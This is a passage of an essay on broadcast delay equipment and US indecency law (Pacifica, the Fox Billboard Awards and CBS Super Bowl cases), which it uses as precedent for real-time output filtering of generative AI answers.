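# Broadcast Standards for Live Content as a Model for Real-Time AI Output Controls

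## How live broadcasts are held back, and what an AI answer has in common with them

An editor can cut a scene from a recorded programme before it airs. In a live broadcast, which transmits an event as it happens, the station learns what a guest or caller says at the same time as the audience. Companies that offer generative AI, software that composes text, speech or images on request, are in a similar position. A chatbot writes its answer only after a user asks for it, and most services display the answer piece by piece while the model is still writing.

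Broadcasters have worked on controlling live content for about seventy years and use three mechanisms. A broadcast delay puts a few seconds between an event and its transmission so that someone can remove a word before it airs. Licensee liability makes the holder of a station's licence responsible for whatever the station airs, no matter who said it. In standards practice, in-house staff hold programmes to written rules. Each is a possible precedent for controlling AI output, and each could succeed or fail there independently of the others. This section starts with the delay because it is the easiest to mistake for a complete solution.

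### The tape delay

Stations adopted the delay because of telephone callers. Early call-in hosts mostly kept callers' voices off the air. When "Party Line" began on KDKA in Pittsburgh in 1951, its hosts, Ed and Wendy King, repeated to the audience what each caller said. *The Early Years of Call-In Talk Radio*, by the media historian Donna Halper (2017), recounts that Joe Pyne, a host known for arguing with callers, told an interviewer in 1952 that putting them on live would be too dangerous. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, also required stations to warn callers with an annoying beep about every fifteen seconds, under a 1947 ruling that lasted until 1972.

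The first broadcast delay is usually credited to WKAP, a station in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where chief engineer Frank Cordaro is supposed to have built a six-second tape delay in 1952 for a call-in show named "Open Mic". The delay gave the host time to catch profanity. It also turned a live telephone call into a recorded one, which the rules of the day allowed a station to air as long as the caller heard a beep. The story is plausible but thinly documented. Telos Alliance's *What You Need to Know About Audio Time Management for Radio* (2014), a post by a maker of studio equipment, credits Cordaro only on the word of "several online sources". In a later article, Halper (2018), in *Talk Radio*, considered both Cordaro and Russell Tinklepaugh, engineer to the New York overnight host Long John Nebel, and concluded that nobody may ever know who came first. The evidence for Tinklepaugh is a 1977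 newspaper article and the recollection of a former colleague. The safest reading is that several American engineers came up with much the same device within a few years, since they had the same tape recorders and the same fear of what callers might say.

The principle is simple. A tape recorder writes sound with one magnetic head and reads it back with another. Move the heads apart and the tape needs time to travel between them:

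delay in seconds = length of tape between the heads (inches) ÷ tape speed (inches per second)

At 7.5 inches per second, a common studio speed, a delay of seven seconds needs 7 × 7.5 = 52.5 inches of tape. The sequence on air then ran like this:

1. The record head writes the voices of host and caller on to the moving tape.
2. The tape travels 52.5 inches, round a set of rollers or across the room to a second machine.
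3. The playback head reads the tape and feeds the transmitter, so the audience hears everything seven seconds late.
4. If the caller swears, the host or an engineer presses a key that mutes the playback head and cuts off the telephone.
5. The bad stretch of tape runs past the muted head while listeners get silence or a jingle, and the engineer then restores the output.

The seven-second delay had no theoretical basis. Richard Factor, vice-president of the equipment maker Eventide, wrote in the trade magazine *db* (1978) that its length came from the distance between the recording machine and the playing machine. Other stations' figures are consistent with this explanation. For example, according to Fatherley's *Telephone Talk and Storz Broadcasting* (2007), WHB in Kansas City got its seven seconds from a 52-inch loop.

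WCAU in Philadelphia started with a shorter delay. Ed Harvey, who hosted the station's call-in show from about 1960, recalled in Radio World's *Talk Radio* that he first had 3.5 seconds to take in a remark, decide whether it was acceptable and hit a key marked "Panic Button". After what he calls an unfortunate incident, on a programme with the coach of the Philadelphia Eagles, the engineers halved the tape speed so that the same length of tape gave seven seconds. This is one man's anecdote, told decades later, but it suggests that 3.5 seconds was too short for at least one experienced host to do all three.

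Short tape loops also wore out fast, and the splice joining a loop's ends made a blip each time it passed the head. Jenkins's *Delay Loop Tape Cartridge* (1972), a patent filed in 1969, addressed both problems by winding a long tape on reels inside a cartridge. Even so, an engineer who worked at KDKA in the early 1990s told Telos Alliance that the loop there lost its magnetic coating so quickly that staff changed it during the hourly news.

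### The dump button, and the minutes after it

A digital delay replaces the tape with computer memory. It measures the sound wave thousands of times a second, stores each measurement as a number, and turns the numbers back into sound some seconds later. Storing seven seconds of good-quality sound took about 2.5 million bits, according to *db*, at a time when 16,000-bit chips were new. Eventide dates its digital delay, the BD955, to 1977. It held 0.8 seconds of sound on each circuit board, or 6.4 seconds on eight.

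With tape, an operator who muted a swear word still had to wait for the tape to pass. In memory, the delay is only the gap between the address where the device writes and the address where it reads, so a command can close it at once. The operator gives that command by pressing the dump button, which cuts the delay from 6.4 seconds to zero and moves the programme to the present. Everything in the memory is lost, including harmless words on either side of the offence. In a worked example in db, a guest begins a sentence about the government and finishes it with an insult. Listeners hear the sentence break off, followed immediately by the host's apology to the guest.

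The station is now broadcasting with no delay, or "without protection", as Eventide puts it, and has to rebuild the delay while the show goes on. Playing the programme slightly slower than it arrives would do this, but it would also lower the pitch of the voices until the delay was full. In his patent *Broadcast delay line*, Factor (1981) rejected this as unacceptable. His device adds delay in jumps of about 8 milliseconds, fading out the current sound while it fades in the sound from 8 milliseconds earlier. Six seconds of delay takes about 750 jumps. The device tries to jump during pauses in speech, where nobody can hear the join. The method therefore depends on speakers pausing, and Eventide calibrated the device on broadcasts by Allison Steele, a New York announcer whose speech had almost no gaps. On aggressive settings, it could make an announcer sound drunk.

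Later machines stretch the sound without altering its pitch. They find the repeating waves inside a vowel or a held note and add repetitions too short for the ear to notice. The arithmetic of recovery is the same for any method that slows the programme. If the output runs 2% slower than the live event, the delay grows by 0.02 seconds every second, and a full seven seconds takes

7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 seconds,

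nearly six minutes. Cover is thin for much of that time. One minute after a dump the operator has 1.2 seconds in hand, which is too little for anyone to hear a word, judge it and press. The 3.5 seconds that failed Harvey come back only after 175 seconds. A caller who swears once is no trouble for such a system, but a guest who swears, gets dumped and swears again half a minute later will probably reach the audience.

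Manufacturers responded by adding memory. Eventide's *The New Standard for Protection* explains that one press on a recent unit removes eight seconds and leaves another 72. Around 2004, when Congress was preparing to raise fines, stations bought devices with up to 40 seconds of delay and a "sneeze" button that deletes sound only while somebody holds it down, according to Radio World's *Find the Time to Save the Fine*. Radio World's *A Push for a Longer Delay* reported that Clear Channel, then a large owner of American radio stations, was installing 20-second delays for programmes monitored from inside the studio. It was also developing a five-minute delay for sensitive shows, which someone outside the studio would monitor. Clear Channel had evidently decided that it needed someone other than the host to judge the content, as well as more time.

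Nearly all this equipment stores sound and deletes it on command without evaluating the content, so the quality of the result depends on the operator. One product from the same years, ENCO's Guardien ($9,995), tried to automate the listening. It combined the delay with speech recognition and two lists, one of words to remove and one of words to log. Guardien is an early example of the approach behind the output filters that AI companies use, which evaluate generated content and can block it. It also has the weakness of any word list, which American indecency law illustrates well.

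### What American law asks of a station

A US station needs a licence from the FCC to use its frequency. The licence runs for a fixed term, and the agency can fine the holder, refuse renewal or, in extreme cases, revoke the licence. Section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 bars the agency from censoring broadcasts or interfering with free speech by radio. But another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1464, makes it a crime to utter "obscene, indecent, or profane language" by radio, punishable by up to two years in prison, and the FCC may enforce that statute through fines (forfeitures) and licence revocation.

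The FCC may not inspect a programme beforehand and strike parts out, but it may review the programme after the broadcast and penalise the station. The government therefore does not control the dump button, but the threat of a later penalty gives the station a reason to install one. Callers have no similar reason for caution because, as db remarked, they are usually anonymous and need not fear any consequence, legal or otherwise.

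Obscene material has no constitutional protection, and stations may not air it at any hour. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 test, obscene material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Indecent material is protected speech, but stations may air it only during certain hours. The FCC defines it as material that describes or depicts sexual or excretory organs or activities and is patently offensive by community standards for the broadcast medium.

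The FCC considers how explicit the material is, whether it dwells on or repeats the subject, and whether it panders or aims to shock. None of these depends only on vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Broadcast Indecency*, a 2013 legal analysis for members of Congress, describes a song that told a sexual story entirely in the names of candy bars. The FCC fined several stations for it because the meaning was unmistakable, though a filter with a list of forbidden words would have allowed every line. The FCC also fined a station for a long on-air discussion of flatulence and defecation that contained no expletives.

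The restricted hours took a decade of litigation to settle. In 1987 the FCC warned stations that they could be penalized for indecent material even after 10 p.m. Congress then ordered a 24-hour ban, which a federal appeals court threw out because the government had to leave some reasonable period open. In 1992 Congress tried a ban from 6 a.m. to midnight, ending at 10 p.m. for public stations that went off the air by midnight. The full appeals court in Washington ruled in 1995 that Congress had given no good reason to treat the two kinds of station differently. Since August 1995 the restricted period for all stations has been 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. The rule is a compromise based on when children are likely to be listening, and it works only because a broadcast reaches a whole region at a known time.

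The FCC can fine the station that airs indecent material but not the network that supplied it. It also appears to have the power to fine performers, but has declined to use it because it considers compliance the job of "the station that chooses to air the programming". In 2006 Congress raised the maximum fine tenfold, to $325,000 for each violation and $3 million for a single continuing act, and inflation adjustments have since raised both figures. These rules cover only over-the-air radio and television, not cable channels, newspapers or websites.

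### FCC v. Pacifica

The constitutional basis for the system is a case that began with a radio broadcast of a comedy record. At about two in the afternoon on 30 October 1973, WBAI, a New York station owned by the non-profit Pacifica Foundation, played a monologue in which George Carlin repeatedly said the words that nobody may say on the public airwaves. A man who had heard it in his car with his young son complained to the FCC. Pacifica replied that Carlin was a satirist of ordinary language and that it knew of no other complaint. In 1975 the FCC declared that it could have penalised the station, but it imposed no fine and put the order in the station's licence file for use if more complaints came. An appeals court reversed the order, partly because it considered the order censorship forbidden by section 326.

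In July 1978 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, for the majority, held that section 326 forbids the agency to edit broadcasts in advance but lets it review them afterwards. He gave two reasons why broadcasting has less protection than other media under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution. The first was that broadcasting is pervasive, since it enters the home uninvited and a listener who tunes in halfway through has missed any warning. The second was that children can easily hear it, since even those too young to read can turn a dial. Stevens compared the monologue to a pig in the parlour instead of the barnyard, meaning that the problem was where it appeared.

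Pacifica's reasoning relied little on the scarcity of frequencies, the traditional argument for regulating radio more strictly than print. The Congressional Research Service traces the special treatment of broadcasting to scarcity, but it also records that in 1987 the FCC stopped treating scarcity as a sufficient basis for indecency rules and relied instead on the idea of a nuisance to be moved to a better hour. Pacifica's reasoning could therefore apply to a medium without scarce frequencies, but only if that medium also reaches people who did not choose it and unsupervised children.

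The majority deliberately kept its ruling narrow, basing it on context, including the hour, the audience and the repetition. Stevens wrote that the case did not involve a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher, or a telecast of an Elizabethan comedy, and that the Court had not decided whether an occasional expletive in either setting would justify a penalty. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote the majority needed, likewise distinguished the "verbal shock treatment" of the monologue from the isolated use of an offensive word. The ruling therefore left open how to treat a fleeting expletive, a single unscripted swear word on live air, and the FCC and the Fox network fought over that question for much of the decade after 2002. A person typing to a chatbot is also in a two-way exchange, and resembles the cab driver and the dispatcher more than the father listening to his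 car radio.

Pacifica did not involve a live broadcast. WBAI chose to play a recording that it could have checked in full beforehand, so a delay would have changed nothing. The radio trade nevertheless took the ruling as a lesson about live shows. Two months later, db opened its article on delays by citing the Supreme Court as proof that broadcasters must exercise control over what they transmit. Factor's firm sold delay equipment and had an interest in that reading, but it was also a fair account of the incentive, because a station that had lost over a recording it chose to play could hardly expect more sympathy for failing to cut off a caller.

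### Where a check fits in an AI answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the user's request and the text so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. With streaming, the company that provides the service sends each token to the user's screen as soon as it is generated. The provider can check the exchange at any of four points. It can screen the request before the model starts. It can hold back the most recent text until an output filter has checked it, while releasing earlier text. It can wait for the complete answer and check it as a whole. Or it can show everything immediately and withdraw an answer that breaks the rules, though the user may already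 have read it.

The text that a provider holds back serves the same purpose as the 52.5 inches of tape, but copying the seven-second delay would be a mistake. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 350 tokens in that time, or about 260 words, which is longer than many whole answers. A delay is also more disruptive in a chat than in a phone-in. The caller and the host talk over the telephone in real time, and only the audience, which takes no part, hears the broadcast late. A chatbot's user is both the other party and the audience, so every second of delay is a pause in the conversation.

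In other ways the provider's job is easier than the station's. A live event continues even when the station has no delay left. After a filter blocks a passage, the provider can end the answer or have the model write another while the user waits, and it never has to take six minutes to rebuild a delay. Models can also write faster than people read. Someone reading 240 words a minute gets through about five tokens a second, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second can hold some text back, and the reader won't notice after a short wait at the start.

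An AI answer has no person at the button. A station has one output and can pay one person to listen to it, but a large provider runs so many conversations at once that nobody could hire enough people to follow them all. A program has to do the judging instead, and the candy-bar problem arises in every conversation, without a host who can hear what the caller means.

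## Fox and the Billboard Music Awards, 2002 to 2012: a delay that did not catch the words

Fox aired the Billboard Music Awards on a broadcast delay in December 2002 and December 2003, but viewers in the eastern half of the United States heard expletives both times. The fullest account of the two evenings is the FCC's *Complaints Regarding Various Television Broadcasts* (2006), an order that draws on Fox's answers to the agency's questions. The order set off the main part of a long court fight over fleeting expletives, and it contains the FCC's clearest attempt to say how much care a station owes its audience when it airs live speech.

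### Two failures with the same equipment

Fox aired the show on a five-second delay in both years. One member of its standards department monitored the broadcast and could press a button to remove material before it aired. Fox also normally sent a second person to the event to review the script and attend rehearsals.

On 9 December 2002 the singer Cher accepted an award for her career. She said that critics had been predicting her exit every year for 40 years, dismissed them with the F-word (the FCC's term), and added that she still had a job and they did not. The operator made the cut too late, so the expletive aired and some of the inoffensive words after it were lost. About 9.4 million people were watching in an average minute, 2.6 million of them under 18.

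A year later, on 10 December 2003, Paris Hilton and Nicole Richie presented an award. They starred in "The Simple Life", a Fox series that put the two on an Arkansas farm. Hilton reminded Richie on air that the show was live and told her to watch her language. Richie's script had her mention "pig crap", ask whether anyone had tried to get cow manure out of a Prada purse, and say that it was "not so freaking simple". She replaced all three euphemisms with swear words. The operator cut the first, and the other two aired.

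The wording of the exchange suggests why the operator missed the later expletives. Sixteen words separate the phrase that the operator caught from the next expletive, which is a little over five seconds at an ordinary speaking pace of three words a second. Fox's delay was five seconds, so Richie was probably swearing for the second time on stage at about the moment when the operator had to cut her first swear word from the delayed programme. The third came eight words after the second, or less than three seconds later. Laughter or a pause would change these figures, but not by enough to make the operator's job easy.

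Fox similarly told the FCC that the operator had a "Herculean task" because he was trying to watch two programmes at once. He had to hear the offending word in the live feed, wait for it to reach the delayed feed, and press the sound or picture button at that precise instant. While he waited, he also had to keep listening to the live feed in case somebody swore again. The dump button used in radio needs no such timing because it discards everything in the delay, whereas Fox's operator was making a small cut in a programme that otherwise kept running.

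A radio station that has just dumped its delay has little protection until the machine rebuilds it, whereas Fox still had its full five seconds when Richie swore again. Fox's system failed because it depended on one person's attention, which had run out. A longer delay alone might not have helped. It would have given the operator more time to decide, but with manual timing, more live speech would also have come between hearing a word and cutting it.

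Soon after the 2003 show, Fox lengthened the delay for live broadcasts and added a second button as a back-up. By September 2006 it had four buttons on every live entertainment broadcast, with more than one person working them. It had also bought technology that automatically edited the right moment of the delayed feed when an operator pressed a button. For artists it thought likely to cause trouble, it had begun to tape some performances in advance and insert them into an otherwise live show. The automatic timing probably mattered most, because it let each operator follow a single programme.

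### How the ease of bleeping became a reason to punish

When Cher and Richie spoke, a single expletive carried little legal risk. The Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in Pacifica had left open whether one could be punished, and the FCC's later practice leaned towards leniency. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the government's later request for Supreme Court review, recounts that for several years the agency acted only against deliberate, repeated use of the words in George Carlin's monologue. In 1987 the agency widened its definition of indecency but still required repetition when a complaint concerned only expletives. Under its 2001 guidelines, a passing reference tended to weigh against a finding of indecency.

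The FCC tightened its policy on isolated expletives after a different awards show. In January 2003 the rock singer Bono, accepting a Golden Globe for best original song live on NBC, used the F-word to intensify the word "brilliant". The FCC's enforcement staff rejected the complaints that October because he had not been describing sex and had sworn only once. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group behind the complaints, appealed to the commissioners, who overruled their staff in March 2004. In the Golden Globes order, the FCC (2004) held that any use of the word carries a sexual connotation, that its use at a nationally televised ceremony was shocking and gratuitous, and that a single use could be indecent. It considered the speaker's intent to offend irrelevant, because a child would hear the word either way. As a second ground, it found the word "profane", a term it had previously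 applied to blasphemy.

Two of the FCC's supporting arguments concerned NBC's conduct. It said NBC had been on notice because Cher had sworn at the Billboard awards the month before and Bono himself had reportedly done so at the 1994 Grammys. It also said that technology now let a station remove one word without badly disrupting the speaker's message. The FCC called the ease of blocking fleeting words "an element in our decision" to act on a single expletive. It encouraged networks to adopt delays and told them that an easy way to stay out of trouble was to "adopt and successfully implement" a system for delaying and bleeping live shows.

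This reasoning makes the legal duty depend on what the equipment can do. When cutting a word meant losing half a minute of programme, a regulator had reason to tolerate the occasional slip. Once stations could easily cut a single word, the same slip looked like a choice not to prevent it. The argument applies readily to AI output. As filters become cheaper and faster, a regulator who followed the FCC would treat a failure to use them as a fault. The word "successfully" is more troubling, because a station that bought the equipment and then missed a word would get no protection from that sentence. The FCC imposed no penalty on NBC, because its own earlier decisions had permitted the broadcast, but it warned that it might in future fine stations for each indecent utterance.

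### "Diligent or reasonable"

In March 2006 the FCC declared both of Fox's Billboard broadcasts indecent without first asking the affected stations for their views, a step it normally took before imposing a fine. Fox and CBS went to court, and the agency asked for the case back so that it could hear their views. After two weeks of public comment, it issued the November 2006 order, which again found both broadcasts indecent and profane.

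Fox argued that it was unfair to hold a network responsible for unscripted remarks on a live show. The FCC partly agreed, having long recognised that punishing a station for offensive speech during live coverage of a public event might sometimes be inequitable. But its earlier decisions also held that a live format was no excuse when "commonly available screening techniques" could remove the surprise. In one case, a radio station suspected that a caller was the man who had told an objectionable joke eight minutes earlier, and still put him on the air without a delay. So the agency examined what Fox had known beforehand and what it had done about it.

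Four facts counted against Fox. The script gave Richie crude material with euphemisms, which made an ad-lib more likely. Fox had bleeped her at least nine times in the three episodes of "The Simple Life" that it aired in the days before the ceremony, yet it did not claim to have cautioned her about its standards. The same delay and staffing had failed at the previous year's show, and Fox had added no precautions. Finally, Fox could have used better arrangements, such as extra buttons or a longer delay. The FCC was not persuaded that Fox's efforts had been "diligent or reasonable".

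The third fact is the strongest, because running an unchanged system after it has failed at its job is much better evidence of carelessness than one missed word, which even a good system will sometimes let through. But part of the FCC's case came from Fox's candour. The FCC cited the improvements Fox made after the 2003 show as proof that improvement had been possible, and the "Herculean task" as proof that the old system was inadequate. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs made after an accident, because allowing this would discourage repairs. For the same reason, when an AI provider strengthens its filter after an incident and explains frankly why the old one failed, neither action should be used as evidence against it.

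The FCC never applied the test to Cher's remark. Fox argued that its five-second delay system had worked on earlier shows, which is a reasonable defence for a first failure, but the FCC did not rule on that argument because broadcasters could not have known in 2002 that one such word was punishable. It thought Richie's remarks would have broken even the older rules, because she described excrement literally, used more than one offensive word and, judging by her fluent delivery, had planned what she said. The FCC fined nobody for either show and promised not to hold the broadcasts against the stations at licence renewal.

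In the same order, the FCC denied a complaint about a third slip. In December 2004 a contestant from the CBS series "Survivor" used a vulgar word for a liar in a live interview on the network's morning programme. The presenter, Julie Chen, said on air that she hoped the cue had been ready and that there was a delay, but the word was broadcast. CBS called the segment a news interview, and the FCC deferred to that description, although it acknowledged that critics saw such segments as promotion for the network's own shows. It said that news had no outright exemption but called for "the utmost restraint" from the agency. The type of programme therefore decided the outcome, and the agency did not examine whether the delay or its operator had been at fault.

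That month, the law firm Pillsbury warned clients in its *Special Advisory to Broadcasters* (2006) that a five-second delay might not be an adequate defence, and advised stations to avoid the seven words from Carlin's monologue and their variations.

### The price of delaying everything

Before the FCC ruled, Fox, CBS and NBC sent it joint comments (Fox Television Stations, 2006) that included a declaration, made under penalty of perjury, by Andrew Setos, the Fox group's president of engineering. Setos estimated the cost of putting a delay on all live programming, including news and sport.

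| Live programming | Delay equipment, replaced every five years | Staff and support, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network entertainment | about $100,000, already installed | no figure given |
| Network news and sport | about $1 million | about $440,000 |
| 35 Fox-owned stations, two operating positions each | $3.5 million ($100,000 a station) | about $16 million |
| The same stations, four operating positions each | $3.5 million | about $32 million |

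Delay equipment costs each station $20,000 a year when spread over five years, while staffing two positions costs about $457,000 a year, nearly 23 times as much. Staffing four positions, as Fox did on its network shows, would double the staff cost. The networks compared these costs with the median pre-tax profit of stations in the smallest markets, about $225,000 a year, and said that delaying all live programmes could conceivably cost such a station more than it earned.

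The comparison is imperfect because the $16 million covers stations that Fox itself owned, and a small station with a half-hour of local news would need to cover fewer hours. Setos made no estimate for small stations. But the equipment alone would cost the median small station 44% of one year's profit, and someone would still have to operate the delay. It seems plausible that a universal delay would push some small stations out of live television, even if the exact figure is uncertain.

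The networks said money was the lesser problem. They argued that even experienced, trained standards staff would always miss something, and that fear of large fines would make stations cut more than the law required. In one delayed music broadcast, they said, an employee removed part of a song because he or she thought the singer had sworn, but a later review found no expletive. They also said that one fleeting word could cost more than $65 million under the new maximum fines. At $325,000 a station, the fines for a programme carried by 200 stations would total $65 million.

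The FCC answered most of this. It agreed that no system is foolproof and said it would take human error into account when choosing a remedy. It also said a case like Richie's would not merit the maximum fine. On overblocking, it quoted an appeals court's view that some self-censorship is inevitable and "not necessarily undesirable". It considered the risk of an over-zealous employee cutting too much at an awards show less important than keeping such language off the air.

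The FCC was most persuasive in arguing that a short delay would take little away from a live broadcast. Viewers in the Mountain time zone had seen the 2003 show an hour late, and those in the Pacific time zone three hours late, with the expletives removed. Of 32 awards shows in the record, only the Academy Awards aired live in every time zone. Transmission already put "live" pictures three to six seconds behind the event, so with a delay of five to fifteen seconds, viewers would learn the winner eight to eighteen seconds afterwards. Fox also used delays on live entertainment after 10 p.m., when the indecency rule did not apply, so it must have had other reasons for wanting them.

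The FCC did not address the dollar figures. It said that holding Fox responsible imposed no undue burden, and that it would not consider breaking news or sport because the case involved neither. Nearly all of the cost Setos calculated came from news and sport. The FCC was defending a duty to use an existing $100,000 system properly on an awards show, while the networks were attacking a duty to delay everything. Each side was largely right about the duty it had in mind. The weak point in the FCC's position was that a station manager could not tell from the order which duty applied to a live report from a football crowd.

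### The Supreme Court in 2009 and 2012

Fox and the other networks returned to the federal appeals court in New York, which ruled for them by two votes to one in 2007. It held that the FCC had reversed its policy on fleeting expletives without a reasoned explanation. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four on 28 April 2009, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency changing course must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove them better than the old ones. He found that the FCC had met that standard. He also accepted the argument that technology had made bleeping easier, which supported stricter enforcement.

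Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the main dissent, joined by three colleagues. According to Oyez (2008), he considered the new policy arbitrary because the FCC had not adequately explained why it had changed. Local broadcasters had told the agency that they could not afford bleeping equipment and might give up live coverage of events such as council meetings and local sport, and Breyer found that the FCC had not addressed this. Scalia doubted the danger, since small-town stations rarely book foul-mouthed celebrities. That is a fair point about probability, but it does not answer Breyer's concern, because a station may reasonably decide not to carry a council meeting live if there is even a small chance of a fine that could exceed its annual profit.

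The 2009 decision concerned only administrative procedure. The case went back to the appeals court in New York, which in 2010 struck down the entire indecency policy as unconstitutionally vague. The court noted that the FCC had excused the same words in news interviews and in works where they were artistically essential, and that broadcasters had to guess which programmes would qualify. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court took the case together with one in which the FCC had fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million, for about seven seconds of nudity in the police drama "NYPD Blue".

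In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the orders against both networks without dissent. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion rests on fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know what the law forbids before the state punishes them for it. The 2001 guidelines, in force when all three programmes aired, gave broadcasters no notice that a single expletive or a moment of nudity could be indecent. The FCC announced that rule in March 2004 and then applied it to the earlier broadcasts.

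The government conceded that Fox had lacked reasonable notice but argued that Fox had suffered no harm because the agency had not fined it. Kennedy rejected this argument because the FCC had statutory power to count past offences when setting future fines, even if it now promised not to, and because a public finding of wrongdoing could damage a broadcaster's reputation with viewers and advertisers. As an example of damaging language, he quoted the agency's statement that Fox had not shown reasonable judgment and responsibility.

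The Court therefore set aside the finding about Fox's precautions with the rest of the order, and no court decided whether a five-second delay with one operator was reasonable care. The "diligent or reasonable" test is a useful example of how a regulator might judge a safeguard, but a weak precedent. The Court also declined to decide whether the fleeting-expletive policy violated the First Amendment or whether Pacifica was still good law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed only with the result, wrote that Pacifica was wrong when it was decided.

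### Indecency policy since 2012

Both sides claimed to have won. The Parents Television Council welcomed a defeat for the networks, while the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, a free-speech group on the other side, described the indecency rules as "on life support" (Richards and Weinert, 2013). *Punting in the First Amendment's Red Zone*, which recounts these reactions, concludes that broadcasters knew no more than before about what they could air. *FCC v. Fox* (Leslie and Rasmussen, 2013), written from the side of press-freedom lawyers, proposes a clear exemption for fleeting expletives in every kind of programme, because an exemption for news alone would leave stations guessing what counts as news. This rule would be easy to follow, but it would remove the FCC's reason for asking about delays and allow what the agency feared, which was expletives aired one at a time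 in the middle of the afternoon.

In April 2013 the FCC announced that it was focusing on egregious cases, and asked the public whether it should keep pursuing isolated expletives. It still proposed a fine of $325,000, then the maximum, in 2015 against WDBJ, a station in Roanoke, Virginia, for a few seconds of a sexually explicit image in a recorded news item. The FCC appears never to have issued the modified policy that the Court had invited, so the formal position is the one the 2012 ruling left. Under the Golden Globes order, a single expletive in the restricted hours can count as indecent, and stations have had notice of that since March 2004. Whether the Constitution allows a penalty for a single expletive is still an open question, so stations have to plan live shows without knowing the answer.

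### Redundancy, known risk and reasonable care in an output filter

Fox's second, third and fourth buttons are a form of redundancy, whose effect can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose one operator misses one swear word in ten. If four operators fail independently of each other, all four miss the same word once in 10,000 times. But if one word in 50 is so garbled that nobody recognises it in time, the failure rate cannot fall below 2%, no matter how many operators Fox adds. Adding operators also increases the number of wrong cuts. If each operator wrongly cuts one song in 100, and any of the four can make the cut, viewers lose nearly four songs in 100.

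The same arithmetic applies to an AI provider, but its filters vary less than four human operators, who differ in hearing, vocabulary and alertness. Two copies of one output filter make the same mistakes, and two filters trained on similar examples will share many of them. A provider gets more from checks that work differently, such as a filter that reads the text as it appears and another that judges the finished answer against the user's request. A program avoids the problem that defeated Fox's operator, because it can attach its verdict to the exact words it has judged instead of waiting for them to come round again. Automation also avoids most of the wage bill in Setos's estimate, so cost is a weaker excuse for a large AI company than it was for a small station.

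Known risk is harder to apply to AI providers because of their scale. Fox aired this ceremony once a year, so the 2002 failure stood out and the network had twelve months to respond. A provider that delivers ten million answers a day, with a filter that fails once in a million, has ten failures every day. If any earlier failure made the next one unreasonable, every provider would always be at fault. A workable test would depend on whether failures of the same kind recur and how long the provider takes to respond after learning of them. Providers can learn from their logs which subjects and phrasings have got past the filter, much as Fox knew about Richie from nine bleeps. Fox eventually taped its riskier acts, and providers can similarly stream ordinary answers with a short delay and check the whole answer first where trouble is likely.

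A regulator would have to write such a test down before applying it. The FCC had a plausible view of what careful broadcasting required in 2003, but it lost its case because it announced the rule after the broadcasts. A regulator of AI output would likewise have to state in advance which kinds of failure count, how quickly a provider must correct a known failure, and whether a correction can later be used as evidence against the provider.

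## CBS and the 2004 Super Bowl: what a licence holder answers for

On 1 February 2004, less than two months after Nicole Richie swore on Fox, CBS aired the halftime show of the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, to nearly 90 million viewers. The show was live, with a delay on the audio but not the video. Justin Timberlake joined Janet Jackson as a surprise guest for the last number. While singing a line about having her naked by the end of the song, he tore away part of her costume, and her right breast appeared on screen for nine-sixteenths of a second.

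The FCC had acted against Pacifica on one listener's complaint, but it counted more than 542,000 complaints about the Super Bowl broadcast. CBS replied that over 85% were form letters from campaign groups. The agency fined the network $550,000, the maximum of $27,500 for each of 20 stations that CBS owned. It did not dispute that CBS had neither planned the exposure nor known about it. The appeals therefore raised the question of why a licensee should answer for something a performer does without its knowledge, which the Fox case had not addressed. The fullest discussion is in *CBS Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), a judgment of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, although its reasoning on that question no longer has legal force.

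### A delay on the sound only

CBS had reviewed and revised the script many times, checked the performers' wardrobe, and turned down other artists who had behaved offensively on air. It pointed out that Timberlake had sung the same song live on national television several times without incident. The five-second audio delay was there in case somebody swore, but the system had no way to remove a picture.

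A picture delay could have caught the exposure, although it lasted only nine-sixteenths of a second, or about 17 frames of American television. With a five-second delay, an operator would have had as long to react to it as to a swear word. CBS told the FCC that a picture delay was "entirely unprecedented" and that engineers had to devise one after the incident. The FCC answered that a company like CBS could have managed it, and pointed out that the network delayed the pictures of an awards show a few weeks later. The court thought the later delay proved little, since CBS might have built the equipment because of the Super Bowl. But Fox said the delay operator on its own show in December 2003 had a picture button as well as a sound button, which suggests that the technique was less novel than CBS claimed.

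AI services that produce several media can have the same gap. A provider may filter a model's text before releasing it but release the same model's images and speech unchecked. A separate filter for each medium closes most of the gap, but some content is harmful only in combination. The FCC found the exposure shocking and pandering partly because of the lyric that went with it. Similarly, a photograph of a house and the caption "see you tonight" would each pass a filter, though together they could be a threat. A provider therefore also needs to check the complete output.

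### The performers as employees

In its first order, in March 2006, the FCC reasoned that CBS had acted wilfully simply because it had deliberately broadcast the halftime show, whether or not it intended to broadcast nudity. On that view, every mishap in a live programme is a wilful violation. When it reconsidered the case in May 2006, the agency dropped this argument and relied on three others. It said that Jackson and Timberlake were CBS's employees, that a licensee remains responsible for keeping indecent material off the air even when contractors do the work, and that CBS had wilfully failed to guard against a known risk.

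Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The FCC argued that CBS, through its sister company MTV, which produced the show, had the right to control everything from the script and staging to the wardrobe, and that this right was enough to make CBS liable.

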